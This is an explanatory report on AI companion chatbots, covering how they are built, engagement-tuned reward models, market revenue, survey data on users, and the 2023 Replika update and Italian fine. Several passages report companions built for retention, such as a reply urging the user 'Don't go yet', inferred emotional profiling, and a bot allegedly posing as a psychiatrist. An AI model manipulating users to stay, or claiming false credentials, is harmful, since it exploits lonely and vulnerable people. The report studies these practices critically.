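# AI companions: the demand for them, the harms reported, and how design and law respond

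## What an AI companion is and how it is made

An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker designs or markets for a continuing personal relationship with the user, whether friendly, romantic or supportive. Replika, Character.AI and Talkie are well-known examples. They run on large language models, as ChatGPT does, but the user typically talks to one named character over weeks or months. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) distinguishes companions from assistants in three ways: companions give empathetic rather than neutral replies, have no task to finish, and are meant to support a long-term bond.

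The distinction between an AI companion and a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot that a company sells for many tasks, is not always clear. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* that in November 2026 Meta gave its Muse agent live voice conversation, hundreds of voices and an avatar whose expressions change during the conversation. These features bring Muse close to being a companion, but Meta still offers it as a helper that does work, so it remains an assistant by design, even if some users treat it as a companion.

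A therapy app aims to treat symptoms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression from such specialist chatbots. A companion character with a clinician's persona is harder to classify. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI's owner in May 2026 over a bot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

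A game character serves a story or a set of rules. MiniMax, the Chinese developer of Talkie and its sister app Xingye, calls its characters NPCs (non-player characters, a video game term), but also writes that three years is long enough for a user to form a deep bond with one.

The definition so far is based on design, but researchers often define AI companions by use instead, and this choice greatly affects the numbers they report. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked chatbot users to pick their main reason for using one (relational, entertainment, productivity or curiosity) and treated the relational answer as companionship. By that test, a ChatGPT user can count as a companion user, while someone who tries Replika out of curiosity does not. The wording of survey questions also affects the count. In a US and UK survey described by Axios in *AI companions are filling the human connection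 gaps* (2026), nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds had some experience of using chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10% of people in every age group reported feeling an emotional bond.

### From language model to companion

A language model predicts what text is likely to come next, given the words so far. Developers turn it into a companion by adding software around it and training it further. To see what each addition does, suppose a user named Dana types "The interview went badly." A plain assistant might express sympathy and offer to go over the questions for next time.

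The easiest addition is a persona, the character that a chatbot plays. The developer (or, on Character.AI, often another user) writes a description, and the software places it ahead of the conversation. For example, Dana's companion might be Theo, a 29-year-old baker who works night shifts, has a dry sense of humour and has known Dana for a year. The same model now answers "Their loss. What did they ask you?" The persona changes only the text that the model continues, not the model's weights.

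Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected text, does change the weights. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research fine-tuned GPT-J for its companion app. GPT-J is an open model with six billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The company trained it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data had produced bland replies. MiniMax now uses models to generate much of its training dialogue. Models play both the character and the user, a planning module steers the plot and emotional tone, and another model periodically rewrites passages that have drifted. After this kind of training, Theo's reply reads like a scene in which he puts down the dough and asks Dana to start from the beginning.

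A language model by itself carries nothing over from one session to the next, so memory requires separate software. The software saves facts and past exchanges, then inserts the relevant ones into later prompts. Theo can then ask whether this was the museum job and whether the curator Dana dreaded was on the panel.

Assistants also have memory. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT's memory that updates stored memories as time passes (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). The more telling difference is what the software saves. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants built on similar machinery. GAIA, an assistant, accepts only the user's own statements as evidence about the user. Miru, a companion, also stores the model's impressions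 of the user's emotional triggers and of how the relationship is developing. GAIA would save that Dana had an interview on Tuesday, while Miru might add that Dana fears rejection and comes to Theo when hurt, which Dana never said. This difference doesn't hold in every case, since another companion in the sample, N.E.K.O, records users' corrections. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it and did not examine commercial products, so their findings don't establish what Replika or Character.AI keeps.

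A voice and an avatar make a companion's reply feel more like a person's, though they add no information to it. Rijo cites Texas court documents that list humanlike cues at Character.AI, including typing indicators, "um" and "uh", and programmed pauses that imitate someone composing a message.

Companions can also send unprompted messages. A chatbot ordinarily runs only when the user sends something, but a timer, which developers call a heartbeat, can also run the model. Dana wakes to "Kept thinking about you at the ovens. Did you sleep?" The model generated this message when the timer fired, and the phone displayed it. The ovens were invented, and no thinking had gone on overnight.

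Defaults matter when software can message users unprompted. Dylan-heartbeat, a companion add-on that Feng and colleagues examined, sends the model's output straight to the user's phone unless the model outputs an explicit "no action" marker. In Sentient, an assistant, the model judges whether a suggestion is worth sending, and the code holds notifications during quiet hours. Feng and colleagues suggest that declining a "thinking of you" message may feel more like rebuffing someone than switching off a feature, which is plausible, though they did not measure it.

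The remaining step is tuning on what users do. Irvine and colleagues give an unusually full account of it. Their dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, with a record of whether the user kept writing, whether the user pressed the button for a different reply, and any star rating. They used these signals to train a reward model, a second and smaller network that estimates

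$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is a candidate reply, $u_{1:i}$ are the user's messages so far, $r_{1:i-1}$ are the chatbot's earlier replies, and $y_i = 1$ means the reply counts as engaging. In the standard set-up, the chatbot drafted four replies and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

The company then gave separate groups of new users the chatbot with or without a reward model, and followed them for thirty days. It tried three definitions of "engaging":

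| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users still active at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so a 30% gain would raise the number of users who stay for a month from 10 in 100 to 13. The version that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so even in commercial terms "engagement" means more than one thing. The table does not include a measure of whether anyone felt better.

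Suppose one of the four draft replies to Dana is "Get some sleep, and ring your sister tomorrow" and another is "Don't go yet, tell me the worst question." Under the first definition, replies that come just before a user leaves count as failures. A reward model trained on that definition will tend to give the first draft a lower score, even though no engineer wrote a rule against sending people to bed. The different-reply button carries no such penalty. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour in chatbots, has a category for the second draft, called "retention". Its other categories include sycophancy, claims to human qualities, and replies that present the chatbot as better company than people.

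MiniMax recently described a more elaborate version of the same approach. The company trains the model itself on patterns in how users regenerate replies and on time spent, having found that session length predicts satisfaction better than the number of turns does. It also noticed that conversations drop off after about twenty turns and concluded that lasting retention depends on a stable emotional connection, so it designs the product to build one.

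### Why people respond socially to software

AI companions depend on people having social feelings toward things that aren't people, as they have since the first chatbot. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at MIT that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's words. It scanned each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template, and put the pieces into a stock reply. For example, "It seems that you hate me" matched a template built around "you" and "me", and the program replied, "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a content-free remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

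Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because patients assume that a therapist's remarks have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats. Users likewise supplied the understanding that the program lacked, and they confided in it. The habit of reading a mind into such output became known as the ELIZA effect.

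In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues tested the idea that "computers are social actors". Participants took a lesson from a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching. They rated the computer's performance either on that same machine or on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, with about ten people in each group. Participants seemed to soften their criticism for the computer, as people do when the person they are judging asks for their opinion. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon attributed such results to people mindlessly applying social rules to computers out of habit.

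The finding has not aged well, at least for desktops. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and got 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar's reading is that the effect belongs to new technology and fades with familiarity. There is another possibility, which Heyselaar raises too: people now assume that computers share data, so they may have been polite in both rooms. (Both new averages do sit close to the original "polite" score, for what a comparison across thirty years is worth.)

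This probably shouldn't count much against social responses to companions. Both experiments deliberately used a machine with no name, face or voice that called itself "this computer", whereas companion developers add such cues. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts for similar reasons that the effect still holds for chatbots, but does not test this. Novelty could still wear off. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people's ratings of a chatbot friend's intimacy and likability fell with each conversation.

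Habit also cannot explain the attachment of users who have thought hard about how their companions work. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One had set up the timer that woke her agent. On one scheduled run, the agent looked up a school she had once mentioned regretting not attending, which moved her. She knew the waking was programmed, but she saw the search as the agent's own decision. The interviewers recruited people who already had such relationships, so the study doesn't show how common this is. Still, the interviews make it hard to believe that explaining the mechanism, or reminding users that they are talking to software, will reliably end the attachment.

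An older comparison is the parasocial relationship, a fan's attachment to a celebrity or fictional character who does not know the fan exists. Attachment to a companion is also one-sided, but the companion answers, and at any hour. De Freitas argues that attachment theory fits better. The theory identifies attachment by four signs: people stay close to the attachment figure, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw from it the security to get on with life elsewhere. De Freitas considers the evidence for the last sign the weakest. A companion can also appear to need care, which gives the user a second reason to stay. Theo's "Don't go yet" offers Dana comfort and also makes leaving feel a little unkind.

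### Loneliness, dependence, displacement and how to study them

Arguments about harm tend to confuse loneliness, emotional dependence and social displacement. Loneliness is the feeling of having less or poorer company than one wants, and people with plenty of friends can have it. Emotional dependence is relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that the user finds hard to reduce or that crowds out other parts of life. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as involving intense craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. Daily use alone meets neither definition. Social displacement happens when time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Dana might end the month less lonely and quite able to put the app down, but having had two fewer dinners with friends. A housebound man who talks to a companion all day may be dependent on it without any social displacement, because he had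 no company to lose.

The kind of study limits what researchers can conclude about cause. A one-off survey can show how many people use companions and whether they are lonelier than non-users, but not whether the companion made them lonely, loneliness led them to the companion, or something else, such as a move to a new city, led to both. Surveying the same people repeatedly shows which change came first, but a break-up between two rounds can still cause both the use and the loneliness. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so the groups start out alike on average and researchers can attribute a later difference to the assignment. The conclusions still depend on what the comparison group received. De Freitas notes that the strongest studies of whether companions replace human contact, a four-week trial and a twelve-month panel, both lacked a group without AI. A trial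 in which everyone has a chatbot can show that one version does more harm than another, but not whether people would be better off without one. Chai's thirty-day test also compared randomly drawn groups, and it is good evidence that the reward model made people come back, but it measured nothing about their lives outside the app.

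## The market for companion apps and who uses them

Chai's app is one of several hundred, and most of the others earn very little. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, gives a widely repeated count from Appfigures, a firm that estimates app downloads and sales. In mid-2025, 337 companion apps were active and earning money, 128 of them new that year. Users spent $82 million on them in the first half of 2025, 64% more than in the first half of 2024.

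Appfigures counted apps that let users talk to characters with a personality, whether ready-made or created by the user. Its total of 337 excludes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok, as well as any companion apps launched since 2022 that had disappeared from the stores for lack of downloads or revenue.

This is a small market by the standards of AI. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* (2026) summarises estimates from Sensor Tower, another app-data firm, which put revenue from all mobile AI apps at more than $5 billion in 2025. If companion apps earned $82 million in each half of that year, their share was about 3%. (Appfigures projected "over $120 million" for the full year. Taken literally, that would mean sales more than halving after June, so it makes more sense as a cautious floor.)

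The top 10% of companion apps earned 89% of the category's revenue. If that share held for the first half of 2025, about 34 apps averaged roughly $2 million each in that period, and the other 300 or so averaged $30,000.

The word "girlfriend" appears in the names of 17% of the apps, compared with 4% for "boyfriend" or "fantasy". These counts measure what developers chose to launch, so they don't support the article's conclusion that girlfriend apps are the most popular kind. The popular apps the article lists (Replika, Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Chai) don't have "girlfriend" in their names.

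### Why published figures differ so much

Growth seems to have sped up since then. According to DigitalToday (2026), Sensor Tower estimated that in-app revenue at companion apps rose about 30% in the first quarter of 2026 from the quarter before, faster than for any other kind of generative AI app. Appfigures' earlier figure of 64% a year equals about 13% a quarter. However, the Sensor Tower estimate covers only one quarter, and the two firms may not count the same apps.

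PolyBuzz and Chai earned the most in that quarter, followed by Zeta, an app from the South Korean company Scatter Lab in which users invent characters and continue stories with them. Zeta's growth came largely from Japan, which overtook South Korea in 2026 as its biggest source of downloads. Heavy marketing accompanied that growth, and no other generative AI app had a larger share of advertising exposure on TikTok.

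Some pages about "the 2026 market" reuse the 2025 count. One by RoboRhythms gives 337 as the number of apps "now" and reports the $120 million projection as money already earned. It also calls the 128 new apps a 38% expansion, but they were 38% of the total and a 61% increase over the 209 older apps. A page that cites either 337 apps or $82 million is probably using data from mid-2025, whatever year is in its headline.

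Analysts' forecasts for AI companions often run to billions of dollars, far more than the app-store estimate of $82 million. Part of the difference is revenue that app-store estimates leave out. Sensor Tower's estimates include purchases in Apple's and Google's stores, but not advertising revenue or purchases in other app stores. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* notes that this excludes regions such as China, where people mostly download apps from stores run by domestic companies. Store data also omit subscriptions bought on a company's own website. These could be substantial for some apps. Zeta's site, for example, had more than a million visitors a month by the end of 2025.

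The definition of the market probably matters more. A Chinese market notice, *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), puts ChatGPT's in-app revenue at more than $200 million for July 2026. If an analyst counted, say, 5% of this as spending on companionship, that would add about $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, as much as Appfigures projected for all dedicated companion apps in 2025. OpenAI doesn't sell companionship separately, so any analyst who includes ChatGPT has to guess the share.

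Assuming fast growth can also make a forecast very large, even when the definition of the market stays the same. At 64% growth a year, an annual figure of $164 million (twice the figure for the first half of 2025) would pass $1 billion in less than four years. Such a forecast depends mostly on the growth rate lasting.

### How the apps earn money

Companion apps earn little per download. Ariel (2025), in *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?*, estimated from Appfigures data that Character.AI had earned $11.5 million from 57 million downloads since its release, after Apple's and Google's fees, or about 20 cents per download. If the stores took 30%, users paid about 29 cents per download. Across the category, lifetime spending was $221 million over 220 million downloads, or about $1.00 per download before fees.

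The category's figures for 2025 are inconsistent. BusinessGhana reports that revenue per download rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18, but $82 million in revenue over 60 million downloads is $1.37. Downloads also grew faster than revenue (88% against 64%), so revenue per download should have fallen, from about $1.57 a year earlier. A difference in how Appfigures treats store fees might explain the gap between $1.18 and $1.37, but it wouldn't explain why BusinessGhana reports a rise.

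The average is low partly because most people who download these apps never pay. Those who do can usually subscribe to unlock better features or lift limits, or buy credits to spend on extra messages, images or gifts for a character. The apps make money from everyone else through advertising. Dootchi, a Chinese-made companion app for foreign markets, uses the two main methods, showing adverts with its free basic features and selling several tiers of subscription. It passed four million downloads within three months of launch.

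How a company makes money affects what it has reason to optimise. Subscriptions earn more when users renew, which favours the kind of retention that Chai measured at day 30. Credits bring in money when a user wants one more picture or reply straight away. Advertising earns more from a long conversation than a short one, even if the user never spends anything, because there is more time to show adverts.

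### MiniMax's companion business

MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its filings give an unusually detailed view of a companion business. CSC Financial (2026), a Chinese broker, dates the company's first companion app, Glow, to the end of 2022, only a month after Character.AI, and says Glow grew into Talkie and Xingye. MiniMax launched Talkie, the international app, in June 2023 and Xingye, the Chinese one, that September.

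In its prospectus, MiniMax reported these figures for the two apps together:

| | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sept 2024 | Jan–Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly active users | 2.9m | 14.7m | 12.4m | 20.1m |
| Users who paid at least once | 0.12m | 0.59m | 0.49m | 1.39m |
| Revenue from subscriptions | $0.6m | $4.0m | $2.9m | $6.6m |
| Revenue from credits | $0.2m | $0.9m | $0.7m | $1.0m |
| Revenue from advertising | none | $14.6m | $9.9m | $11.2m |
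| Total revenue | $0.8m | $19.5m | $13.5m | $18.8m |

Advertising supplied three quarters of Talkie and Xingye's revenue in 2024. Its share fell to 60% in the first nine months of 2025 as subscriptions more than doubled. An estimate of consumer spending in app stores would leave out advertising, and therefore more than half of what the apps earned.

In the first nine months of 2025, the two apps earned about 10 cents a month per active user, down from 12 cents a year before. Fewer than 7% of users paid anything. Those who did spent about $5 each over the nine months, so the typical paying user was hardly a big spender. (An average can hide a few people who spend a great deal, and MiniMax gave only the average.)

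Total user counts can overstate how many people use these apps regularly. By September 2025, Talkie and Xingye had reached 147 million users, counting every device or account that had ever opened either app, but only about 20 million were active in an average month. Most people who try these apps evidently don't keep using them.

But the number who stay has grown quickly. New users fell slightly, from 55 million in the first nine months of 2024 to 51 million in the same period of 2025, while monthly active users rose by more than 60%. Subtracting average monthly new users from average monthly active users gives a rough count of returning users, which rose from about 6 million to about 14 million. This is consistent with MiniMax's stated aim of building a lasting emotional connection, though an app that steadily gains new users will accumulate some regulars anyway.

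Popularity didn't quickly lead to profit. Every reply takes computing power, and computing accounted for 97% of MiniMax's cost of sales in the first nine months of 2024. Talkie and Xingye brought in all of the company's consumer revenue in that period. The gross margin on consumer products was −23.5%, meaning that MiniMax spent about $1.24 in direct costs for every dollar of consumer revenue. Those costs included some products that were not yet earning anything.

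A year later the margin had reached 4.7%. By then Hailuo AI, MiniMax's video generator, was earning almost as much as the companion apps, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from Talkie and Xingye. MiniMax's services for businesses and developers had a gross margin of 69% in the same nine months.

Gross margin also leaves out the cost of finding users. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists $87.0 million of selling and distribution expenses for 2024, more than four times what the two companion apps earned that year. The figure covers the whole company, but most of it was spent on promotion. MiniMax cut the total to $51.9 million in 2025 and relied more on users recommending its apps to each other.

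Since then, companion apps have become a smaller part of the company. Talkie and Xingye made up 64% of revenue in 2024 and 35% in the first nine months of 2025. In MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), all consumer products, including Hailuo, account for 37% of revenue, so the companion apps' share must be less than that. Their revenue may well have grown, because consumer revenue doubled to $42.6 million, but revenue from businesses and developers grew eightfold.

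Companion apps have kept their audience. In the July 2026 figures in *7月海外AI应用市场分析*, Talkie alone had more than 30 million monthly users outside China, although this number comes from an outside tracker and may not match the count by MiniMax, Talkie's developer.

### A leading lab sells a romantic companion

In July 2025, while MiniMax was moving from companions towards general-purpose AI, Elon Musk's company xAI added several animated companions to its general-purpose assistant, Grok. BusinessGhana describes them as an anime girl, an anime guy and a snarky 3D fox. The girl, Ani, is a romantic companion. By launching her, one of the leading AI developers entered a market with many small apps that have "girlfriend" in their names.

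The market data also leaves out Ani. Appfigures treats Grok as one of the big general chatbots, so a Grok subscription bought mainly to talk to Ani isn't included in the $82 million, and using Ani doesn't add someone to a count of people who have downloaded companion apps.

### Who uses AI for companionship

Surveys can include people who use assistants as companions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, conducted before a trial of chatbots with different levels of relationship-seeking behaviour. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

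Of the people who reported such use, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. The UK's AI Security Institute, which presents the same survey, notes that respondents could name more than one product. Because 33% of the sample reported such use, users of companionship products were less than 2% of the whole sample, or about 33 people.

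In this one survey, the share of people using an AI companion is therefore 33% if any emotional use in a year counts, 8% if the use must be weekly, 4% if it must be daily, and less than 2% if it must involve a dedicated product. Even in a survey of two thousand people, the last group is far too small to support conclusions about Replika or Character.AI users.

The 33% figure may be somewhat high for the country as a whole. The sample matched the UK census on age, gender and race, but its members came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They probably use AI more than average, and Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were eleven times more likely to have sought companionship from it. The category is also broad, since someone who once asked ChatGPT for advice after a row with a sister could reasonably count that as emotional support.

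Younger adults were more likely to have used AI in this way. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 60-year-old's odds were less than half those of a 20-year-old.

A year later, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of AI users turn to it for personal support, emotional advice and company. Among people who used language models at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, and a quarter had what they considered meaningful conversations with them at least occasionally. Practical tasks were much more common, with 64% using the models for those "very often".

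This 31% and the 33% from 2025 can't show a trend, because the 31% is a share of regular users and the 33% is a share of all the adults in the sample, including those who rarely or never used AI. The Oxford question also counted asking for help with a decision, which is a looser test than companionship.

The highest percentages are for teenagers. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of companion use as high as 70% among US teens. A figure like this is better for showing how many teens have encountered the technology than how many rely on it, since the UK figures are much lower for daily use than for any use in a year. The survey Axios described has a similar gap between trying chatbots for companionship and feeling a bond with one.

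Even a small share of a general assistant's users can outnumber the users of a successful companion app. ChatGPT had about a billion monthly users in July 2026. If 3% of them used it mainly as a companion, that group would be as large as Talkie's audience outside China. Counting companion apps is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people use AI as a companion.

### What people want from them

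There is less evidence on why people use AI companions than on how many do, but it suggests that dedicated apps and general assistants attract people for somewhat different reasons. In the Oxford results, emotional support included talking through problems, which people can do with the assistant they already have. The dedicated apps sell characters and fiction more directly. Zeta's users continue stories, Dootchi promotes role-play, and MiniMax presents Talkie and Xingye to investors as an entertainment platform. However, a company's description of its product doesn't establish why people use it, and MiniMax also advertises the characters as "emotionally responsive".

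Motives can also change with use. Someone might install Talkie for a fantasy adventure and three months later be telling the same character about a divorce. *The Rise of AI Companions* asked chatbot users for their main reason, so it would count this person as an entertainment user or a relational user depending on when it asked. The UK question instead combines companionship, social interaction and emotional support, so a yes doesn't show which of them the person was looking for.

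Some users become strongly attached. The AI Security Institute found that negative posts in a Reddit community for Character.AI users spiked when the service went down, and some people described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post in a fan community are likely to be among the keenest users, so these posts are evidence that such attachment exists, but not of how common it is among the millions who open a companion app each month.

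## Replika: support, attachment and the removal of erotic role-play in 2023

Luka, a San Francisco start-up, launched Replika in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared. The company described it as a friend with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved" (quoted in Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, *Too human and not human enough*, 2022). Luka told people going through depression or anxiety that Replika "genuinely cares about you".

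Basic conversation was free. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), a subscription cost $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $300 for life. Subscribers could choose the companion's role (friend, sibling, mentor, partner or spouse), make voice calls and use erotic role-play, in which the companion exchanged flirtatious and sexual messages with them. About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Luka was therefore recommending the app to people in distress while charging users for its romantic and sexual features.

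### The evidence that Replika helped people

The most striking claim for Replika's benefits comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 students in late 2021. The researchers emailed randomly chosen users of the app and offered a $20 gift card for a questionnaire that took most of an hour. Respondents had to be adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. They completed standard scales of loneliness and social support, then answered 13 open questions.

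On the loneliness scale, 90% of respondents were lonely, including 43% who were severely or very severely lonely. Half described Replika as a friend or companion, 18% described something like therapy, and 24% reported changes in their lives, such as coping better with stress, while 37% reported no benefit. Most did not say whether Replika affected their contact with other people, but almost three times as many said it had encouraged such contact as said it had replaced it.

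Thirty students, or 3%, wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their statements are good evidence that some users believe Replika saved their lives, but not of how common such cases are or whether these students would have attempted suicide without it.

Self-selection makes it hard to estimate how often this happens among Replika users. Maples and colleagues emailed users at random, but the recipients decided whether to answer, and people who are grateful to an app have more reason to spend an hour on a survey about it. The one-month rule also excluded anyone who had tried Replika, felt worse and left. The paper puts Replika's total users at almost 25 million, but it would be a mistake to take 3% of that and credit the app with preventing 750,000 suicide attempts.

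Even a representative sample would not show whether Replika prevented suicide attempts. Suppose that, without Replika, 40 of every 1,000 lonely students come close to an attempt in some period, and 38 of them step back because a friend calls, the mood passes or they find another reason to wait. If all 1,000 use Replika, several may credit it because they were talking to it that night, even if they would have stepped back anyway. To measure Replika's effect, researchers would need a similar group of students who don't use it, and the group would have to be very large because attempts are rare. The paper's "comparison group" doesn't meet this need because it consists of the other 976 Replika users. Maples and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias and call for further study before anyone draws conclusions about whether such apps work.

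The survey also describes an older version of Replika, for which clinical psychologists from the University of California, Berkeley had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges. The app referred users who mentioned suicide, depression or abuse to human help, and Luka had not programmed it to start intimate conversations. If Replika did save lives in 2021, it may have done so partly through those features rather than through companionship.

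### Users who felt responsible for their companion

Laestadius and colleagues looked for harm by searching Replika's main Reddit community for posts from 2017 to 2021 containing words such as "depression", "lonely" and "therapist". They analysed 582 relevant posts from 500 accounts. Negative or potentially harmful experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts contained both.

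Many of the harms involved emotional dependence, in which users stayed attached to Replika despite its bad effects on them. Unlike people who overuse other technology, such as video games, these users believed that Replika had needs and feelings of its own, and they adjusted their behaviour to suit it.

Laestadius and colleagues trace this dependence to a combination of three conditions: the user needs support, Replika's support works at least partly, and its replies give the impression of a sentient partner in a two-way relationship. If the support didn't work at all, the app would be easy to give up. Dependent users could suffer from Replika's unsuitable replies to people in need, from its demands on them, or from Luka changing what it could do. De Freitas suggests that feeling responsible for a companion could also lead to social displacement, since users may give it care that they would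 otherwise give to people, but this is a prediction for future studies to test.

The counts of 218 and 144 don't show that Replika harms more people than it helps, because the search terms picked out posts about mental health and people often go to a forum when something has gone wrong. The student survey probably over-represented people content enough to keep using Replika. The two sets of findings are compatible in any case, because someone with nobody else to talk to may get relief from Replika and for that reason find it hard to leave when it starts to hurt them.

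### February 2023

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, citing risks to children. According to the Garante's later decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users even when they said they were under age.

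Luka cut off access from Italy and removed erotic role-play worldwide. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the order, although the order covered only people in Italy.

Luka removed erotic role-play without warning users. Companions that had taken part in it now answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject", and users didn't know why or for how long. People on the free version, who had never had erotic role-play, also complained that their companion's personality had changed. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companion, with erotic role-play restored.

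### How strongly users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 posts from Replika's Reddit communities in the weeks before 3 February with 9,721 from the rest of that month. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Because people were posting far more overall, the share of negative posts is more informative. It rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by 1 point around the same date in 2022 and fell by 4 around a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise. The increase lasted for nearly a month.

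The share of posts containing phrases that suggest poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose five-fold, from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts), but such posts remained rare. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) presents the five-fold increase as part of the "first causal evidence" that changing an app can harm users' mental health, but De Freitas and colleagues say that the Reddit data cannot establish cause. The timing and the two comparisons leave little doubt that the change upset people. It is much less clear how badly it upset them, or how many of Replika's users were upset, since most never post on Reddit.

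The causal claim rests instead on experiments with imagined updates. In one, 320 users of various companion apps read that their companion either was unchanged or had become cold and rejected them. Some also read that they could return to the old version. They then rated how far they would mourn, on a scale up to 100:

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
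| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Coldness raised expected mourning by about 42 points, and the option to return reduced that increase by about 12. When nothing had changed, offering this option made participants slightly more uneasy, perhaps because they suspected a hidden change. These are large effects, but participants were predicting their feelings about a fictional event, and people often overestimate how much a loss will hurt. The experiment also tested coldness in general rather than the removal of sexual content.

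De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. A further experiment with 302 users supports this explanation, because even improvements could feel like a loss. Expected mourning was 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion understood language better, and 40 when it became able to talk to thousands of people at once and love hundreds of them.

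Mourning Replika seems to involve more than annoyance at losing a product. When 120 Replika users imagined various losses, they expected to be no more disappointed at losing Replika than their favourite app or car, but they expected to mourn it more. The only loss they expected to mourn more than Replika was that of a pet. Replika's chief executive helped recruit these users through the company's official channels, so they were probably among its keenest users.

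Later research supports this. De Freitas reports that the Replika change produced stronger signs of loss on Reddit than OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did, and that users who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* describes a study of 29 people with romantic Replikas, some of whom reported emotional breakdowns after an update. The youngest participant was 16, although Luka restricts the app to adults. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of altered or lost companions and found descriptions of experiences similar to break-ups or to grief that other people don't take seriously. Half of the studies were qualitative and none was a randomised trial, so the review can't show how common such grief is.

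### The Italian case and the fine

In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka introduced age checks, a clearer privacy policy and a way to report inappropriate replies. The investigation continued, and in April 2025 the authority decided that Luka had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. The fine was €5 million, or about $5.6 million, as reported in Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025). The Garante found three main failings as of 2 February 2023:

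- Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data (Articles 5(1)(a) and 6).
- Its privacy policy did not properly tell users what happened to their data (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13).
- It had no age checks, although it said that the service was for adults (Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1)).

Article 5(1)(c) requires companies to collect no more data than they need. A company that means to serve only adults doesn't need children's data, so Luka collected too much by failing to keep children out. The Garante dropped a separate charge about children's consent because Luka did not officially offer Replika to children.

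None of these grounds concerns emotional dependence, and none makes erotic role-play between an adult and a chatbot unlawful. The Garante objected to sexual content because children could receive it. It gave Luka thirty days to correct its remaining faults. When the Garante announced the fine in May 2025, it also said it had opened a new investigation into how Luka trains the model behind Replika.

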